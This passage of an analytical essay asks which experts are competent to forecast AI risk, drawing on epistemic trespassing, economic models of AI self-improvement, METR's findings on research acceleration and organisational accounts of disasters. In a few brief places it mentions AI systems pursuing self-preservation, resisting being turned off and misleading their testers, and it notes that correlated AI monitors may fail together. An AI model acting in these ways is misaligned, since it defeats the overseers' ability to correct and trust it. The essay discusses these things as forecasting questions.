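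Outsiders may also apply the tests unfairly. Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026) report that politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise. One precaution is to write down what knowledge a question needs before learning the candidates' views.

### Doing the work and being able to discuss it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of specialist knowledge. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it, and it comes from spending a long time with them. Collins spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing any of their physics. In a test reported in 2006, Collins and one of these physicists answered the same questions, and nine other researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist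 from the answers. Seven couldn't decide, and two chose Collins.

Specialists need this ability too. About a thousand physicists work on detecting gravitational waves. Collins says that members of one subgroup could not do another's work without a long apprenticeship, yet the subgroups still coordinate.

On the withdrawal question, a sociologist who had spent two years inside an AI company might be a better judge than a more distinguished one who had never visited. The first sociologist couldn't train a model but would understand why engineers took one warning seriously and ignored another. An engineer with years on a product safety committee would have a similar advantage over other engineers. An outsider can check for this kind of knowledge by asking machine-learning researchers whether the sociologist has described their work correctly. Passing that check doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts,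 because a person can talk fluently about a field whose experts predict badly.

### When experience teaches

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled professionals such as firefighters, tried to establish when experienced people can reasonably rely on intuition. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) names two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that the signs an expert notices have a stable relationship to what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those regularities through practice with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether an intuition is sound. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* reports that researchers have largely agreed since the 1990s that expertise in making decisions develops only under specifiable conditions.

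Kahneman and Klein contrast anaesthetists, who soon see the effects of what they do, with radiologists, who often never find out whether a diagnosis was right. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor who seemed gifted at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined each patient's tongue with his fingers and didn't wash his hands, so he was spreading the disease himself.

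Machine-learning researchers may learn within hours or days whether a change to a system worked, but their job gives them almost no practice in predicting what a board of directors will do when warned that a system is dangerous. A regulator who has handled dozens of drug recalls has had more relevant practice, if AI companies behave like drug companies. An AI executive knows the people involved but may face such a decision only once. It is also hard to learn from the outcome, because if a company withdraws a system and nothing bad happens, nobody finds out whether the warning was correct. Managers who ignore a warning without any harm following may wrongly conclude that such warnings are safe to ignore.

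Both conditions apply only to intuitive judgment. A historian who collects fifty past warnings and counts the withdrawals isn't relying on intuition. The count will be informative if those cases resemble the new one.

### Experts outside their field

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) is about experts who pass judgment on questions outside their field. For example, the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, later said that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found that it did not have the promised effects.

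Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, and its experts as people with enough evidence to answer them responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Experts trespass when they answer questions in a field where they lack the evidence, the skill or both. The hard case is a question that needs the resources of two or more fields, which Ballantyne calls a hybridized question. For example, the cause of the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period is a question for palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers. A geologist who answers it alone may be trespassing, even though the question is partly geological.

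Ballantyne considers three defences of trespassing. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, but outsiders seldom know enough to dismiss it. Another is that evidence from the trespasser's own field already settles the matter, but then it is hard to explain why informed people still disagree.

The third defence is that skills carry over from one field to another, and sometimes they do. When the psychologist Samuel Wineburg asked people to interpret conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington, specialists in American history did best, other historians came next and school students did worst. But people also apply familiar methods where they don't work. When researchers told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number. An AI researcher who predicts what a company would do by assuming it simply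 maximises profit may be making a similar mistake.

Ballantyne advises trespassers to learn the other field, have a colleague from it test their answer, or limit their confident opinions to the parts they know. He also allows conditional claims of the form "if the other field shows that p is true, then q follows". An economist can therefore estimate how a company would respond if repairing its system took six months, without an opinion on how long the repair would take.

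In *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* (2021), DiPaolo instead treats trespassing as an abuse of expert authority that neglects how vulnerable novices are to experts. This account covers trespassers who don't realise what they are doing, and it explains why the fault is specific to experts, since few people defer to an amateur with the same opinion. On this view, a famous AI researcher who assures a newspaper that companies will always heed warnings does something worse than one who gives the same opinion in an anonymous survey. But for someone collecting probabilities, Ballantyne's concern about accuracy is just as serious in the survey.

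Other critics defend trespassers. *Friend or Foe?* (2024) points to scientific discoveries that depended on them, but a list of successes doesn't show how often trespassers fail. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers think, but that they must also know when to defer and to whom. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics writer Noah Smith doubts that trespassing does more harm than good and asks who gets to draw the boundaries. His objection about boundaries is strong here because no discipline has an established claim to the behaviour of AI companies. Ballantyne himself suspects that people have to trespass to answer most important questions.

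### Would a company withdraw a profitable AI system?

A forecaster would need a more precise question, such as whether the company would stop offering the system within 30 days of its own safety team warning in writing that the system could cause mass casualties. Each group of candidate experts knows something useful about this but lacks something important.

| Group | What it knows | What it lacks |
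|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | How strong the technical evidence is, and whether a repair could make withdrawal unnecessary | Training in how boards, investors and lawyers decide |
| AI safety specialists | Which test results indicate serious danger, and how a system might conceal it | Experience of withdrawals in other industries |
| Economists | What withdrawal would cost, and how rivals and customers would respond | A way to judge whether the warning is credible |
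| Sociologists | How warnings get lost or softened on their way to senior managers | Knowledge of how quickly an AI failure could develop |
| Political scientists | When governments can force a withdrawal, and how companies resist | A view of what happens before the government finds out |
| Historians | What companies did about earlier dangerous products, and why | Past products with such varied uses that changed so quickly |
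| Superforecasters | How to combine past frequencies with the details of a case | Specialist knowledge of most of those details |

In one early case, in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. But the company could restore the previous version, so it probably gave up little revenue. The case is weaker evidence of what a company would do if it had no replacement for the system.

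Some people would let AI researchers lead, because the social question of whether a company would withdraw a faulty system depends on what the system can do. If engineers can repair the fault in a day, withdrawing the system disrupts little. If the system writes most of the company's software, withdrawing it could stop the company's other work, whereas a car maker can recall a car without stopping its other work. A social scientist who doesn't know these facts may choose the wrong past cases for comparison. The argument's weakness is that two companies with identical systems and warnings could still decide differently.

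The best argument for letting social scientists lead is that executives, directors and lawyers decide how a company responds to a warning that threatens its revenue. Sociologists and economists have studied such decisions in other industries, while nothing in an AI researcher's training covers them. AI researchers who have worked in the companies know the people involved, but they know them as colleagues, and their own jobs may depend on the outcome. Social scientists, however, may have an outdated picture of the technology.

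A third position is that nobody is an expert yet, because nothing like this has happened before. In *AI Timelines: Where the Arguments, and the "Experts," Stand* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a similar argument about when AI would transform the world. He wrote that no expert consensus supported or contradicted his claims, because no field of experts studied the topic, but he didn't think people should ignore it until such a field existed. A small field of AI forecasting has since developed, but it has paid much more attention to what AI will be able to do than to how companies would respond to a warning.

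Karnofsky's position fits the withdrawal question as a whole better than it fits the parts. Nobody has watched ten AI companies make this decision, but some people have watched drug companies make a similar one, and others can tell whether a particular fault is repairable. It therefore seems sensible to let AI researchers describe the possible situations and estimate how likely each is, and to let social scientists estimate the chance of withdrawal in each. With invented figures:

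| Situation | AI researchers: how likely | Social scientists: chance of withdrawal | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair takes a week | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Repair takes a year | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| No known repair | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **56%** |

If the AI researchers swapped their first and last figures, the total would fall to 38%, even though the social scientists hadn't changed their minds. The two groups would still need to talk, because the social scientists might point out a situation that the AI researchers had left out, such as a warning that never reaches the chief executive.

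### Does unfamiliarity with AI safety explain low concern?

Each side in these disputes can accuse the other of ignorance. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. The respondents rated their familiarity with four machine-learning terms and four AI safety terms, and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

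Of these experts, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term means that systems with different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to agree that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks of AI (a correlation of −0.23) or that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI (−0.30). Both correlations are weak, and even the stronger one accounts for only 9% of the variance. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

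The correlations could also arise because people who already worry about AI then read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey. There were only about ten of them, but they knew the vocabulary and were worried, and the sample was small enough that they could have produced much of the correlation. Field emailed 1,090 people and only about 10% replied, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

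Field also ran an experiment in which each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for low concern, the warnings should have increased concern. Concern rose slightly overall, but too little to show that the readings had any effect. But a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for knowing a body of research, so this is only weak evidence against Field's explanation.

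In the same data, respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, an advanced machine-learning topic, were more likely to agree that artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about (a correlation of 0.28). Neither correlation shows who is right, though a sceptic could take this one to mean that worried people don't understand machine learning. Ballantyne admits that astrologers have evidence and skills he lacks. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are presumably more likely to believe in it, but that is no reason to think it true. Finding out who is right would require comparing predictions with events, and the survey recorded no events.

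Field also didn't test anyone's knowledge of economics, sociology or law, so the survey can't show whether AI experts understand companies. One of its nine statements, "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", raised a mixed question. Overall, 35% agreed. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average was 1.3 among safety researchers, 2.7 in industry and 2.9 among academics. Some people may have disagreed because they thought a system could resist, and others because they thought a company wouldn't give up the revenue. To distinguish the two groups, a survey would need separate questions about whether engineers could turn the system off and whether managers would tell them to.

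## The pace of innovation and diffusion: what economists and AI researchers each know

Experts who predict how fast AI will change the world are usually answering two questions at once: whether AI speeds up its own development, and how quickly capable AI changes the wider economy. The answers could differ widely. An AI company might double the pace of its research while most hospitals and factories went on working as before. Both answers matter for the risk of catastrophe. If AI improves itself quickly, governments have less time between a warning and a disaster, which ought to make even Mara less confident that they would act in time. If AI spreads quickly, more of society depends on systems that might fail, although more people also see what those systems can do.

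### How AI research could speed itself up

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula for how much output a given input produces. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI a version that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Leaving out a constant, it is:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology and R is research effort. For AI, A usually means algorithmic efficiency. If a new training method produces the same ability with half the computing power, A has doubled. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell about 700-fold by 2026.

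The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort raises growth. It is normally below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling effort raises growth by 62%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and effort stays the same, each doubling of technology cuts growth by 24%.

So with a fixed number of human researchers, progress slows down. It may not slow down if AI does the research. Suppose AI does all of it, and that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Effort is then proportional to technology, or R = cA, where c is a constant. Putting cA in place of R gives:

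growth rate of A = (cA)^λ × A^(−β) = c^λ × A^(λ − β)

Since c^λ never changes, only the exponent λ − β matters. If λ is larger than β, growth rises as technology improves. If they are equal, growth is constant, and if λ is smaller, growth falls. With λ at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, two values of β give very different futures:

| Doubling of A | Months needed if β = 0.4 | Months needed if β = 1.0 |
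|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 9.7 | 14.8 |
| Third | 7.9 | 18.2 |
| Fourth | 6.4 | 22.4 |

The doubling times in the middle column shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 64 months. No real process can do that, so the formula must fail at some point, but a great deal could happen before then.

### What past growth implies

Past growth lets us estimate the ratio λ/β. If technology has grown at a steady rate, research effort must have risen just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. The formula then implies that λ/β equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort. AI that supplied its own research effort would accelerate if this ratio were above 1.

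In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb showed that research productivity, the growth that a given research effort produces, had fallen in many industries. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This decline alone isn't enough evidence against an acceleration. Over about four decades, chip density doubled roughly twenty times while research effort doubled about four times, a ratio of around five doublings of density for each doubling of effort. Chips weren't doing the research, so their progress didn't accelerate. For the US economy as a whole, the economists' data imply a ratio of only about a third.

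For AI, Cunningham and colleagues put the ratio at about 1. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, and that the staff and chips devoted to research have grown at about the same rate. They then ask how strong the feedback is while people still do much of the work, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems into one score. The loop has three steps:

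1. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points.
2. Each extra point has raised research productivity by about 9%, judging by how much engineers say AI helps them. So 0.065 points adds about 0.6%.
3. With a ratio of 1, 0.6% more research effort eventually produces 0.6% more efficiency.

Each round is smaller than the last, so the feedback fades. It would sustain itself only if an extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure is rising and may cross this threshold soon.

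The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because they cover different stages of training. If the other figures stay fixed, the 0.6% falls to 0.2% with 1.5-fold growth and rises to 1.2% with tenfold growth, which is enough for acceleration.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, traces most of the uncertainty to how fast AI becomes more efficient. In the model, AI must both take over more kinds of research task and do more work with each chip for progress to accelerate. If AI only learned new tasks, it would spread a fixed stock of chips too thinly, and if it only became more efficient, it would end up waiting for people to do the remaining tasks. Progress accelerated in 49% of all simulations, in 85% of the fifth with the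 fastest efficiency growth, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

An economist can show why this number matters, but someone inside an AI company has to supply it. Since 2024, outsiders have had only rough estimates of the computing power behind leading models.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

The calculation with R = cA assumed that research needs only researchers, but they also need chips to test their ideas. If a thousand AI researchers have to share the chips that a hundred people used before, most of them may spend their time waiting.

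Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other. It is the percentage by which companies increase their computing power per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one can largely make up for a lack of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits how much the other can contribute. If it is zero, adding researchers without adding chips has no effect.

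Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from data for 2014 to 2024. They show that if σ is above 1, AI research accelerates under the condition already given, λ > β. If σ is below 1, it accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find, which they consider implausible.

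Their baseline estimate was 2.58, which implies that researchers and chips were strong substitutes. They then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. Because models keep getting larger, a realistic experiment needs more chips each year, so the price of an experiment rose faster than wages even though chips became cheaper. With this measure, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two estimates cover the same companies and years but lead to opposite conclusions about whether an acceleration is possible.

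The data are too thin for more statistics to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and their headcounts didn't separate researchers from other staff. For research computing, they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that fraction to every company and every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used nine times as much computing power as final training runs. Using the wrong fraction would matter little if the true one were constant, but if it changed over time, that could make the −0.10 estimate unreliable. The baseline estimate is also insecure, since it fell from above 1 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently.

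AI researchers can help determine whether small experiments reliably predict how large models will behave, which the spending data can't show. If the predictions are reliable, a clever researcher can use fewer chips by running small tests, and the optimistic estimate is more believable.

The same issue affects claims about productivity inside the companies. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that need not mean they were doing eight times as much research. Kwa, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, considered the case in which everything other than coding is a strict bottleneck. Engineers who used to spend half their time coding could then at most double their output of code, however fast the coding became. An eightfold rise suggests that they are substituting code for other things,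 such as careful thought about which experiment to run, and the extra code is probably worth less than the original code.

### METR's findings of November 2026

The best recent evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from researchers who worked inside a company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of two or three full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident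 that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models was not the cause.

These figures are less firm than they look. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Most of the test tasks also have clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment about the cause. Access to the data doesn't remove all disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

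*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses the economists' formula to estimate how much research labour would have to increase to double the pace of AI progress. The growth of training compute hasn't sped up, so all of the acceleration would have to come from algorithms, which would need to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Cotra assumes that researchers and experimental computing power matter equally, so labour would have to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Ideas have also been getting harder to find at an increasing rate, so the required rise may now be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, but this is weak confirmation because developers in an earlier METR experiment badly misjudged how much AI helped them.

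Squaring the figure means assuming that σ is 1, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. If σ were close to zero, no amount of extra labour could have doubled the pace without more experiments. METR's finding is therefore some evidence against the pessimistic estimate, unless the computing power available for experiments also grew faster.

A second set of data came from OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. METR's analysis of 13 of the models, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times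 as fast.

This may have a different cause, so it may not add to the evidence from Anthropic. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. This would produce the same sharp bend in the graph without any contribution from AI. Progress has sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best scores to April 2024, which roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length.

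Pretraining loss also reflects only part of a model's training. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could make its models much more useful without changing their pretraining loss.

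AI researchers are the right people to judge gw's explanation, because they know what a failed training run looks like and how long a fix takes. Economists have more practice working out what caused a change when several things changed at once. They also know that a company that expects a breakthrough hires more people and buys more chips, so a simple comparison would exaggerate what the extra people and chips achieved. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to combine the two kinds of knowledge, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

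### How long earlier technologies took to spread

None of this shows how soon AI will change the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster, so AI can practise such tasks millions of times, but nobody can check as quickly whether a new way of running a hospital is better. AI research could therefore accelerate for years before economic growth did.

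Even a broadly capable technology takes time to spread. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them, on average, 45 years after their invention. The lag varied widely, and newer technologies spread faster. The average also includes many poor countries, whereas a forecast of AI risk depends mostly on the few countries that build and use the most advanced systems.

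The economic historian Paul David explained one such delay. Power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. A factory of the time had one large steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let engineers lay out the factory in the order of the work, often in a new single-storey building. Few owners wanted to demolish a factory that still worked, so manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s.

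Whether electrification belongs in the reference class for AI depends on facts from both economics and AI research. AI reaches companies through computers they already own, so they don't have to wait for old buildings to wear out, as many factories did with electrification. But a bank that uses AI to write reports that nobody reads any faster is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with one big electric motor and kept its old layout. Economic historians can estimate how long reorganisation takes, while AI researchers can say how much of it the technology will require and whether AI agents could do some of it.

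Early data are hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. Karger and colleagues describe research that found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A study of Denmark found a similar fall, but it was not strongly linked to whether firms had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Labour economists know several reasons besides AI why young people lose jobs first, whereas an AI researcher might take the American figure as confirmation that AI is replacing junior staff.

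### Why economists' forecasts differ so much

Acemoglu's growth forecast is the smallest in the debate. He multiplies the 4.6% of tasks that firms would automate within ten years by a cost saving of about 14% on each, which gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. If firms used AI for half of all tasks, with the same saving on each, the gain would still be only about 0.7 points a year. The calculation counts the savings from each task once and leaves out any effect AI might have on the speed of later progress.

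In the models that Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek review, AI can do both production and research. At present, doubling the machines doesn't double output, because there are not enough workers to run them. If AI can do the workers' jobs, an economy can build more machines and more AI, use the output to pay for still more, and use some of the AI to discover better technology. Growth then leads to more growth, as in the formula for research. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for growth far above historical rates, and they put the odds of such growth by 2100 at about 50% if people develop AI that can broadly substitute for human labour.

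Acemoglu's forecast differs from these economists' because they assume that AI can replace people in nearly all work, including research. Estimates by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel support this reading. They used different figures for the tasks that AI could do and obtained 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, around ten times Acemoglu's estimate or more, but they expected the gains to be temporary unless AI also automated the production of ideas. The forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because Acemoglu's covers ten years and a limited set of tasks, while Erdil and Besiroglu's covers the rest of the century and assumes much more capable AI.

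### What if AI does not remain a tool?

The economist Jakub Growiec argues that most economists never seriously consider that assumption. They tacitly expect AI to always remain an ordinary technology and "a tool in people's hands". Growiec thinks competition will push companies beyond using AI as a tool. If a firm automates everything except its chief executive, that person slows it down, and a rival that automates the top job as well may drive it out of the market. On this view, adoption should follow soon after feasibility, so Growiec distrusts the 69-year gap between AI researchers' median dates for machines that outperform people at every task and for the full automation of labour.

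Growiec also says that journals prefer small changes to established models, which makes work on transformative AI very hard to publish. The guide *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* similarly warns that economists may struggle to publish studies of extreme outcomes such as existential catastrophe. If they are right, the published literature overstates how much economists agree, because it leaves out many who disagree. Growiec is a self-described "doomer" and so not neutral, but he knows the profession from the inside.

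Economists can reply that bottlenecks remain even when AI does most of the work. Suppose that every unit of output needs a fixed amount of every task, that AI does some of the tasks at no cost, and that all workers move to the others. If AI does a share s of the tasks, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − s) times its old level:

| Share of tasks that AI does | Maximum output compared with before | Extra growth per year if the rise takes 30 years |
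|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.3% |
| 90% | 10 times | 8.0% |
| 99% | 100 times | 16.6% |

A bottleneck always limits output, but growth can still be fast. An economy in which people still do 1% of the tasks could grow faster than any country ever has. In Tadepalli's model, AI never automates research completely, yet progress can accelerate if the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

Growiec's argument is convincing for bottlenecks that a company can remove. A board can replace a slow chief executive, but it can't replace a planning authority, shorten a clinical trial that must follow patients for five years, or connect a data centre to a power line that nobody has built. These delays affect the company's competitors too, so competition does much less to remove them. Whether governments would remove them is a political question.

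### Which field should answer what

Neither crux belongs entirely to one field. The parts are easier to assign:

| Question | Who should answer it | What the other field should check |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are algorithms becoming more efficient? | AI researchers with access to company data | Economists: how much research effort the gains required |
| Can extra AI researchers make up for a shortage of chips? | Economists, using company data | AI researchers: whether small experiments predict large models |
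| Did AI cause a recent speed-up? | Both together | Each: explanations that the other has missed |
| Which tasks will AI be able to do, and how reliably? | AI researchers | Economists: whether the tasks on the list are the ones that limit output |
| How long will firms take to reorganise? | Economists and historians of technology | AI researchers: how much reorganisation AI needs |
| How much growth follows from a given amount of automation? | Economists | AI researchers: whether AI could also do the tasks left to people |

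Some of the most useful judges already work in both fields. Cunningham and colleagues include economists at universities, METR and Epoch AI, and they have the kind of interactional expertise that Collins acquired among physicists. Where no such person is available, the two fields can divide the work, as they would on the withdrawal question. Economists can forecast growth in 2040 if AI can do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people do now, and AI researchers can estimate how likely each level is. An economist who expects 3% growth in all three cases should then explain which of the last 1% of tasks would hold growth back.

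## Whether institutions would respond in time: what sociologists, political scientists and historians know

Slow diffusion reduces the risk only if somebody uses the extra time. Mara is 95% confident that governments would act in time, and Jonas is 50% confident. They therefore disagree about institutional responsiveness, which is how quickly and effectively governments, firms and other bodies notice a danger and act on it. Few people are experts in all of that, but it divides into four stages, and researchers can establish when each one happened.

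| Stage | Finished when | Who studies it most |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Someone records a specific sign of the danger | Sociologists of organisations |
| Agreeing | A body with authority accepts that the danger is real | Sociologists and historians of science |
| Adopting | A government passes a binding rule | Political scientists |
| Enforcing | The rule takes effect and firms have to comply | Political scientists and lawyers |

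The response is in time if the four delays add up to less than the interval between the first warning and serious harm. Suppose each stage has the same chance of finishing in time, given that the previous one did. Mara's 95% then requires a 98.7% chance at every stage, while Jonas's 50% requires only 84%. An expert who thinks each stage will probably go well may therefore agree with Jonas. But multiplying the chances can give too pessimistic a result, because institutions sometimes skip a stage, as when a company withdraws a product before any law requires it.

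### Why organisations miss warnings

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems with both interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling, where one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity and encourage people to take more risks.

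A group at Berkeley thought some organisations were counterexamples. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) described air traffic control, flight operations on nuclear aircraft carriers and a Californian power grid, which all ran hazardous technology far more reliably than organisation theory predicted. The group attributed this to habits such as a preoccupation with failure and a willingness to let the people who know the equipment override the rules in a crisis.

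The two theories give opposite forecasts for an AI company, and the historical record doesn't clearly favour either. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most dangerous category, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. He put manufacturing in the safest category, although refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred how tightly coupled a system was from how often it failed, which would make the theory circular. But the Berkeley cases are weak counterexamples to his theory. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and enough space between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake.

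Leveson and colleagues conclude that risk depends on the design of a particular system, not its industry. A sociologist who predicts that AI accidents are inevitable, or that a good safety culture will prevent them, is therefore claiming more than the research supports. A better judge would first ask engineers how the system works, including whether an AI agent can change a thousand customers' accounts before anyone reviews the first change, and whether the safety checks fail independently. The space shuttle Challenger had a backup for the rubber O-ring that sealed each joint in its booster rockets, but both rings failed on the cold morning of its last launch in 1986. Two AI monitors with the same training might likewise miss the same problem.

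The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent nearly ten years studying why NASA launched Challenger. A presidential commission had reported that managers under schedule pressure broke rules and knowingly took a chance. Vaughan believed this at first and planned to use the launch as an example of misconduct. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) recounts how this hypothesis failed in the thirteenth month, when she found that the three most controversial "violations" complied with NASA's rules. The commission had taken "waiving" a launch constraint to mean ignoring it, whereas at NASA a waiver was a signed record of an extra review. An engineer's written warning of "catastrophe" sounded desperate to outsiders, but the word was an official category that covered more than 700 shuttle parts.

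Engineers had been finding damaged O-rings for years. Each time, they treated the damage as a possible danger, analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk, and the next successful flight made that decision a precedent. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The warning signs were hard to interpret at the time. Some were mixed, because several flights without damage followed a repair. Others looked weak, because the cause seemed unlikely to recur. Once damage was frequent, it became routine. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that the engineers who worried about low temperatures before the last flight didn't have enough data to persuade the managers.

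NASA's organizational structure made this worse. The lowest level of review involved thick packages of engineering charts and day-long arguments, but these had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes at the top level. Outside safety inspectors were independent, but they visited infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers considered it serious.

The same could happen at an AI company. If its staff have seen fifty harmless cases of a model misleading its testers, they may treat the next one as routine. Outsiders would also depend on the company for information, as readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic already do.

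Vaughan's study also helps show which sociologists to consult. Vaughan's first impression was wrong, and she corrected it using an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews. A sociologist with similar access to an AI company may know something that others don't, but one who only reads the news about it probably has little advantage over a superforecaster.

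### When a disaster changes the law

Even a widely noticed warning can go years without leading to a rule. The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls the disasters that end such delays "focusing events". *After Disaster* (1997) defines them as sudden calamities that make citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem and often press for solutions. The book compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

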